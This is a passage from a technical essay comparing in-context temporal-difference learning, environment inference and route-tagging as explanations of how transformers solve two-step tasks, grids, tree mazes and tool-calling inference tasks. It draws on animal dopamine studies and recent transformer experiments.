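The one-pass learner in the table credits the final reward directly to the button. In-context TD first raises the value of room C, and the next layer applies this new value to all recorded transitions into room C. Most of those transitions started with the blue button, so blue gains more. The two-step task can therefore show that a transformer does more than reinforce whichever choice preceded a reward, but it can't show that the transformer has a separate model of the transitions.

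Akam and colleagues found another pitfall when they simulated a simplified version of the task. In their version, one room gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Even a purely model-free agent seemed to respond to rare transitions. Its values at the start of a trial were correlated with what happened next, because an agent that has learned which button is currently better is more likely to get both a common transition and a reward. The false effect disappeared when the statistical analysis included whether each choice was correct.

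Two other agents are harder to detect. One treats the last trial's result as a cue and learns a fixed response to it, such as "after a reward in room B, press red". The other estimates which room is currently good and has a fixed response to each possibility. Both make choices that look model-based even under the improved analysis, though neither plans by looking ahead through the transitions.

These agents are especially relevant to pretrained transformers, which could learn such responses over thousands of similar tasks. The agent that estimates which room is good has something close to an environment-inference stage, since it encodes the part of the environment that changes and uses it to choose an action. A transformer can infer its environment in this limited way without planning.

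Another problem with the original task is that pretraining a transformer on it for reward would hardly favour planning. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8%. In the simplified task, the model-based agent won on 64.9% and the model-free agent on 59.4%. Kool and colleagues identify several causes of the small difference in the original task, including the narrow range of reward probabilities, the rare transitions, and the second choice, which usually offers a reasonable option in either room.

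### Why a deterministic version is less informative

If red always leads to room B, every reward after pressing red comes through room B. After such a reward, model-free and model-based learners both become more likely to press red, so the reversal that separates them never occurs. Akam and colleagues describe a trade-off: the task needs randomness to distinguish the strategies, but it becomes less rewarding for a planner as randomness increases.

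A deterministic task can still separate the strategies if it has two starting states. Kool and colleagues analyse one such design, in which each starting state has its own pair of options but both pairs lead to the same two rooms. After a reward in one room, a model-based learner should prefer that room from either starting state, whereas a model-free learner should mainly change its preference in the starting state it has just used. In simulations, the model-free learner also showed a slight preference for the rewarded room from the other starting state, because a room that gives rewards now has often been giving them for some time. So a researcher should fit models to the whole history of choices rather than only compare successive trials.

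In-context TD would generalise between the starting states too. When the value of a room rises, the next layer updates the value of every option in the context that led there, including those from the other starting state. It would fail to generalise only if the context contained no transitions from that state.

The task Demircan and colleagues gave Llama had no rare transitions and no second starting state, so it can't distinguish the strategies in either of those ways. The versions in which the transitions or rewards changed halfway would be more informative, because one could compare Llama's choices after the change with those of a planner and a batch TD learner.

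### TD errors over inferred states

Evidence of TD errors doesn't exclude environment inference, because an agent can use TD to learn the values of states that it has to infer. Suppose an agent can't see which of several hidden states it is in. It can still track a belief vector b, which contains the probability of each one, and use it as the state features:

δ = r + γw·b′ − w·b

w ← w + αδb

Here b′ is the belief after the next observation. The TD rule updates the estimated value of each hidden state but doesn't specify how the agent computes its belief. A separate calculation, such as Bayes' rule, could provide the belief. A recurrent network trained by TD might also learn to approximate it, because more accurate beliefs lead to more accurate value predictions.

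*Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes an experiment that makes the difference measurable. The researchers trained 11 mice with an odour that came before either a small or a large amount of sugar water. The amount stayed the same for a block of five trials. A tone marked the start of each block but didn't indicate the amount, so the mice had to work out the type of block from the rewards.

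Suppose the rewards are worth 2 and 10, and both kinds of block are equally common. At the start of a block, agents using either method expect 6, so a large reward produces a TD error of 4 in both. An agent that infers the hidden state, here the type of block, now expects 10, and its error on the next trial is 0. An agent with a single value for the odour and a step size of 0.2 raises its expectation only to 6.8. Its next error is 3.2, and its error on the fifth trial is still about 1.6.

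There is evidence of prediction errors in the brain that reflect inference. In an experiment reported in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, mice chose between two options whose rewards depended on a hidden context. In ordinary Q-learning, the error for one option depends only on that option's own past rewards. If the animal infers the context, the error also depends on rewards from the other option. The study found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward prediction errors, strongly reflected this kind of inference.

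An example with two options shows the size of the effect. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It tries left and gets nothing. The probability that right is the better option is now 0.8, so the expected reward from right is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If right then gives a reward, the error is 0.32. If left had given a reward, the expected reward from right would have been 0.32, and the same reward from right would have produced an error of 0.68. A Q-learner that starts both options at 0.5 has an error of 0.5 in either case.

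Daw and colleagues found a similar mixture in people. They measured activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that many studies had associated with model-free TD errors. The activity also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. These results are correlations between brain signals and fitted models, so they don't reveal how the brain computes the predictions. But they show that a signal can resemble a TD error and still depend on knowledge of the task's structure.

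Rewards can also influence choices through inference, without changing any stored values. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) gives the example of weekends. People behave differently on Saturday because they know what day it is, not because they have relearned the value of going to work. A reward in a transformer's context might likewise change the model's belief about the environment, and therefore its choice, without changing the value it assigns to each action in each environment.

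For Llama, knowing what the TD error depends on is therefore more informative than knowing that a latent correlates with it. A researcher could run a task with two options whose rewards are linked, keep one option's recent history the same, and vary the other's rewards. If the TD latent then responds differently to the same reward from the first option, it depends on more than that option's own history. To test whether an inferred state is responsible, the researcher would have to change an activation that encodes that state and check whether both the TD latent and the choice shift as predicted.

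### Comparing the predictions

Another test is possible because in-context TD uses the recorded transitions in every layer. An experimenter could block the query column's access to the context from some layer onwards. In the earlier two-state example, blocking it after the second layer would leave the value of A at 0.5, although two more layers with access would have raised it to 0.625. A transformer that had already gathered a description of the environment in the query column could finish its calculation without further access. If blocking did not worsen performance, this would be evidence against in-context TD in the later layers. If performance did worsen, the result would be ambiguous, since the transformer might keep a description of the environment in another column.

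The table compares in-context TD and environment inference with a TD learner that processes each transition once. It assumes one-hot features for both forms of TD and an environment that stays fixed unless the test changes it. An asterisk marks a prediction inferred from the definitions and update rules. The other predictions come from the studies of model-free learning, model-based learning and hidden-state inference discussed above.

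| Test | One-pass TD | In-context TD | Environment inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end of the corridor is empty or rewarded; ask about the other end | same value in both cases* | same value in both cases* | opposite values, if exactly one end pays* |
| Double every reward in the context | estimate doubles, if values start at zero* | estimate doubles* | depends on the prior over rewards* |
| Place the reward more steps away than there are layers | depends on how often the route is repeated* | reward has no effect* | reward can still affect the action if no step-by-step planning is needed* |
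| Add many visits to Y; ask about X, which was visited once | depends on the order of the visits* | estimate gets worse if the step size is fixed* | estimate does not get worse on average* |
| Reduce the reward in a room without revisiting the hall | old preference remains | preference changes* | preference changes |
| Reorder complete transitions | values can change* | no change* | no change* |
| Reward a choice after a rare transition | repeat the choice | favour the other option* | favour the other option |
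| Change past rewards from one option; measure the error for the other | no effect | no effect* | error changes if the options' rewards are linked |
| Block the query column's access to the context in later layers | does not apply | estimate stops improving* | calculation can continue if the column already describes the environment* |

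## What do transformers trained on planning tasks compute?

Some trained transformers seem to fit neither account. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, trained transformers to find rewards in grids and mazes, then tested them for stored values and for planning. Neither seemed to determine which actions the transformers chose. Fang and Rajan propose that a transformer does much of the computation while it processes the record of past experience, and stores the results alongside that record.

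### Finding the way after one reward

The three-layer transformer, like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learned to output optimal actions from a record of exploration. The environments were either 5 × 5 grids or tree mazes, which branch repeatedly and have only one route between any two places. New environments used unfamiliar vectors to represent their states, so the transformer couldn't recognise a state by its vector and had to work out from the recorded transitions how the states were connected.

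Once the record contained a single reward, the transformer's return was close to the maximum. Tabular Q-learning and deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table, did worse on the same data. This is weak evidence against in-context TD, because the Q-learners had no prior training, while the transformer had already trained on many similar environments.

The transformer also took shortcuts (routes not in its record) in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. This is harder to explain with simple value learning, because a table of Q-values has no information about a step the agent has never taken.

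A likely explanation is that all the grids have the same shape, so the weights can store it. In every grid, for example, moving two steps right and one up leads to the same square as moving one up and two right. Wang, Blaser and colleagues found that in-context TD did not emerge when transitions stayed the same and only the state features changed, but it was unclear what a model could do instead. The grids suggest that the transformer matches each unfamiliar vector to a position in a layout stored in its weights.

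### Looking for values

Fang and Rajan could decode state values well from the transformer's activations in the grids, but the decoded values followed the straight-line distance to the reward more closely than the number of steps needed to reach it. These two distances can rank squares differently. If the reward is at (0, 0) and the agent moves along rows and columns, the square (2, 2) is four steps away and (3, 0) is three, but (2, 2) is closer in a straight line (2.83 versus 3).

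Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence that the transformer computes values. Across all pairs of different squares in a 5 × 5 grid, the straight-line distance and the number of steps have a correlation of more than 0.96, so a probe for one will usually succeed on the other. The agent's choices don't show which distance the transformer computes either, because in an open grid any step that reduces the straight-line distance also reduces the number of steps left.

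In the mazes, values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward. Three layers of TD could produce about this range, since each layer moves information about a reward back one transition. If the first layer were used for something else, the range would be two steps instead of three.

Discounting could also explain the limit, because it makes distant values harder to distinguish. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the values one and two steps away differ by 0.1, but those ten and eleven steps away differ by only 0.04. Other processes that work backwards from the reward could also have this limit. If the number of layers causes it, each extra layer should extend the range by about one step. Even then, the values could hardly explain good choices in parts of the maze where they are unreliable.

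### Looking for a plan

An agent that plans a route when it has to act needs information about the states between its position and the reward. Fang and Rajan tested whether the transformer needed this information by using attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output, and by blocking attention to selected parts of the record. Both tests indicated that the transformer didn't need the intermediate states at decision time.

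This is good evidence against step-by-step look-ahead from the query state. It doesn't rule out planning at an earlier stage, because the context columns can exchange information before the query column reads them. An intermediate transition may therefore have influenced a column that the query uses. Fang and Rajan similarly propose that the transformer caches intermediate results in the context columns and retrieves them when it chooses an action.

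They conclude that the transformer's strategies are neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. But environment inference, as defined earlier, doesn't require look-ahead. An agent could infer where the reward is and move straight towards it. So the evidence against path planning doesn't count against an environment-inference stage, and Fang and Rajan's proposed strategies need to be judged separately.

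### Directions in a grid

For the grids, the proposed strategy uses geometry:

1. Combine the recorded transitions into an activation for each state that reflects its position. Fang and Rajan found that these representations align across environments with different state vectors.
2. Compare the position of the query state with that of the reward.
3. Find the angle from the query to the reward.
4. Choose the action closest to that angle.

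If the query is (1, 1) and the reward is at (4, 2), the reward is three squares to the right and one up. The angle is about 18° above horizontal, so the agent steps right.

This is close to environment inference. In an open grid, the positions of the states determine the transitions, and the position of the reward completes the description of the environment. The angle alone wouldn't count, because it is almost a decision. This would meet the full definition only if moving the encoded position of the reward redirected the agent correctly from several different squares.

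However, this strategy is narrower than inferring transitions in general. If a wall separated the agent from the reward, the angle could point into the wall, while an agent that had inferred the actual transitions would go around it.

### Tags in a maze

Straight-line direction is of little use in a tree maze, where two nearby places may be far apart on foot. Fang and Rajan propose that the transformer instead tags the stored transitions that lie on the path to the reward. In outline, this would work as follows:

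1. Tag the transition that brought the reward.
2. Tag the transition that leads to its starting point, and continue back towards the entrance.
3. At decision time, look up the recorded transitions out of the query state.
4. If one has a tag, take it. Otherwise, go back towards the entrance.

The last step works because of the shape of the maze. Any place off the path from the entrance to the reward must be on a side branch or beyond the reward, and the only way to the reward from there is back toward the entrance.

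Suppose the entrance E leads to L and R, and each of these leads to two dead ends. One of the dead ends beyond R holds a reward of 1. Only the transitions E → R and R → reward need tags. From a dead end beyond L, the agent goes back two steps to E, then takes the two tagged transitions.

With γ = 0.9, Q-values would lead to the same route. The rewarded step is worth 1, the step from E to R 0.9, going back from L to E 0.81, and going back from the dead end to L 0.729. But if Q-learning starts from zero and passes information back by one transition per layer, it needs four layers to compute the last value. Tagging needs only two, because the agent goes back by default, without calculating what that step is worth.

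### Does tagging amount to value propagation?

The two procedures have a similar form. For a transition from s to s′ by action a, Q-values at convergence satisfy

q(s, a) = r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)

The tagging rule is

tag(s → s′) = 1 if the transition brings the reward or if a tagged transition leaves s′

Both pass information about the reward backwards through recorded transitions. The tag indicates whether a transition leads to the reward, but not how large or how far away the reward is.

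However, the tagging rule fails if the record contains steps in both directions. Once E → R has a tag, L → E qualifies too, and then so does E → L. Soon every transition has a tag, which makes the tags useless. Q-values avoid this through discounting, which makes E → R worth 0.9 and E → L only 0.729. A transformer that uses tags must identify which transitions lead away from the entrance and tag only those. It could learn to do this from the shape that all tree mazes share.

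Tagging also involves no TD errors, because a tag needs no correction once it appears. Doubling the reward would double every Q-value without changing any tag. If the transformer uses binary tags, it performs a kind of backward propagation but not in-context TD.

The tags are also hard to count as an environment-inference stage. They mark a route to the reward but contain no information about the rest of the maze, which remains in the stored transitions. Changing a tag could change the agent's choice at one junction, but that would be like editing a stored decision.

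### Climbing a tree without rewards

An earlier experiment shows that training can produce backward propagation without any values. In *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on random binary trees with 16 nodes. Each prompt listed a tree's edges in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the transformer had to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the full correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

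The transformer finds the path from the root to the goal by starting at the goal and working backward. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that this is easier because each node has only one parent, so the way up is unambiguous, whereas moving down can require choosing among several children.

The first layer copies the start of each edge into the column for its end. A linear probe for the complete edge had an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and a perfect 1.00 after it. In every later layer, an attention head finds the edge that leads to the current node and copies that node's parent into the final column. The transformer can therefore move up at most five levels in one forward pass.

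To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only identifies that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the transformer kept almost all of its performance, which is stronger evidence than a successful probe.

For longer paths, other columns trace parts of the tree upward in parallel and the final column joins the pieces, so information can travel more than one step per layer. If the path is still too long, the transformer checks which children of the current node are dead ends and guesses based on that.

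This mechanism differs from the tagging that Fang and Rajan propose. The goal comes after the list of edges, and each column can attend only to earlier ones, so the edges can't carry tags for the goal. The transformer does the climb in the final column, when it has to answer. But both mechanisms trace a route backwards without estimating values, so a limit on how far a transformer can trace is not specific to TD.

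Other maze transformers seem to contain more complete maps. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Nolte and colleagues found in 2024 that a transformer encoded a maze's connections linearly in the activation of a single token. Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and reported that transformers had world models which affected their behaviour. Such a compact map would be a better candidate for an environment-inference stage than tags scattered over the stored transitions.

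### How the training reward changes the use of evidence

The transformers in these experiments learned from correct actions or paths. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained transformers from rewards instead. They found that the choice of reward determined whether the transformers' decisions took future opportunities into account.

In Wu and colleagues' main task, an agent must identify one of four hidden targets. It can call any of six tools, each of which returns one of three outcomes. The prompt contains the prior probability of each target, the probability of each outcome given the target, and the cost of each tool. Costs, probabilities, the budget and the maximum number of calls vary between instances of the task. The agent can answer at any time, and a correct answer earns a reward that shrinks as the total cost of the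 calls grows. Because the task is small, Wu and colleagues could compute the optimal policy exactly by Bayesian updating and planning.

A simplified example shows why planning matters. Suppose all four targets are equally likely and the agent can make two calls, ignoring costs:

- One tool reveals which pair the target belongs to.
- Two specialist tools each distinguish the targets in one pair.
- A fourth tool names the target directly but is right only 60% of the time, with its errors spread evenly.

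If the agent had to answer after one call, the direct tool would be best, with a 60% chance of success compared with 50% for the pair tool. With two calls, using the pair tool and then the right specialist always succeeds, while starting with the direct tool succeeds at most 73% of the time. An agent following a one-step rule therefore starts with the direct tool, while one that plans ahead starts with the pair tool.

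Wu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with two different rewards. The outcome reward came only at the end and depended on the final answer. The one-step process reward scored each call by how much it immediately increased confidence in an answer, minus a penalty for making the call. It gave a call no credit for later progress. In the table, changes in action probabilities are average total variation distances.

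| Test | Optimal policy | Outcome reward | One-step process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error of a linear probe for the posterior over targets | not applicable | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Change in action probabilities when the evidence is reordered | 0 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Change when the remaining calls increase from 2 to 4 | 0.204 | 0.187 | 0.021 |
| Change when the remaining budget increases from 2 to 4 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 0.018 |
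| Agreement with the optimal policy where a one-step rule would act differently | 100% | 88.7% | 11.4% |

Both models contained almost the same information about the target, and the order of the evidence had little effect on either of them. Bandit models, by contrast, failed similar tests, although those tests measured statistical significance more than effect size. The two planning models differed in how they responded to future opportunities. Wu and colleagues changed the remaining calls or budget but kept the evidence and available actions the same, so only the value of continuing could change the optimal policy.

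The frequency of the rewards doesn't explain this. A third model received a reward at every step, designed so that the total reward favoured the same actions as the outcome reward. It matched the optimal policy in 87.9% of the cases where the one-step rule would have acted differently.

Another experiment used discounts from 0 to 1 to vary how much credit a call received for later progress. Agreement with the optimal policy in these cases rose from 6.9% with a discount of 0 to 49.0% at 0.7 and 87.8% at 0.95, then stayed almost level. At 0.7 and 0.85, the models' action probabilities were closest to those of a policy that looks two calls ahead. The gradual change is good evidence that the training reward caused the difference in behaviour.

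The same contrast appeared when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, on written versions of the task. It persisted when they tested the model on new wording. Returns collapsed when they shuffled the tool descriptions, so the model was using their content.

### Beliefs, values and the prompt

A probe that finds accurate beliefs therefore doesn't show how a model turns them into actions. The task is also a narrow test of environment inference, because the prompt fully describes the tools and leaves only the target hidden. The probe can read the posterior over targets from the model's activations, but Wu and colleagues changed only the prompts, not the activations, so they didn't establish that the model acts on this particular encoding. They acknowledge that their probes can't identify a unique internal algorithm.

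The usual form of in-context TD can't explain these results, because the prompt contains no rewards. The model trained on the outcome reward must still estimate something like the value of another call. It could compute this from the posterior and the remaining resources, using what it learned in pretraining.

Wu and colleagues also showed that transformers can learn to follow a value-learning algorithm when trained to imitate one. They trained a transformer to reproduce the action probabilities of tabular Q-learning on random tasks with five states and three actions. Its action probabilities differed from the algorithm's by an average total variation distance of 0.016, and a linear probe could recover the table of Q-values. When the records grew from at most 16 transitions to 32, the distance rose to 0.067. Models trained to copy Bayesian planning or a bandit algorithm deteriorated much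 less on longer tasks.

The difference is probably due to how the updates combine. A Bayesian update sums evidence, which attention can do over all observations at once. Q-learning processes transitions one at a time, and each update may depend on earlier ones, so it is harder to run in a fixed number of layers than in-context TD, which updates on all transitions together. The result therefore shows that a transformer can represent Q-values, but it is little evidence that transformers would use TD when trained only to act well.

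### The case for a third kind of mechanism

The maze strategy is the best candidate for a mechanism outside the two main accounts. The transformer would process its memories in advance, store partial answers with them, and retrieve the relevant answer when queried. It would not need a table of values or a separate description of the environment.

The training signal makes this plausible. Fang and Rajan's transformer was trained to output correct actions, and in a tree maze the correct action depends only on whether the agent is on the path to the reward and, if so, which way the path continues. Training therefore did not require it to estimate exact values. Wu and colleagues varied costs, budgets and probabilities, so a fixed set of route markers would not have been enough. Their outcome-trained model was sensitive to all the future opportunities they tested.

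The main objection is that the three mechanisms may differ only in how they are described. Tags could be a coarse form of value, and the tags and stored transitions together contain enough information to recover the reward's position. But the mechanisms predict different results. For example, the grid strategy should fail when a wall blocks the direct route, while values computed from enough recorded transitions should lead the agent around the wall.

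A maze with two unequal rewards would distinguish binary tags from Q-values. Suppose a reward of 1 is two steps away and a reward of 3 is five steps away on a different route. With γ = 0.9, the shorter route has a value of 0.9 and the longer one about 1.97. A transformer with accurate Q-values should take the longer route, but switch to the shorter one if the distant reward falls to 1. Binary tags would mark both routes identically in both cases. A fair test would require pretraining the transformer on mazes with several rewards, which might replace the tags with something closer to values.
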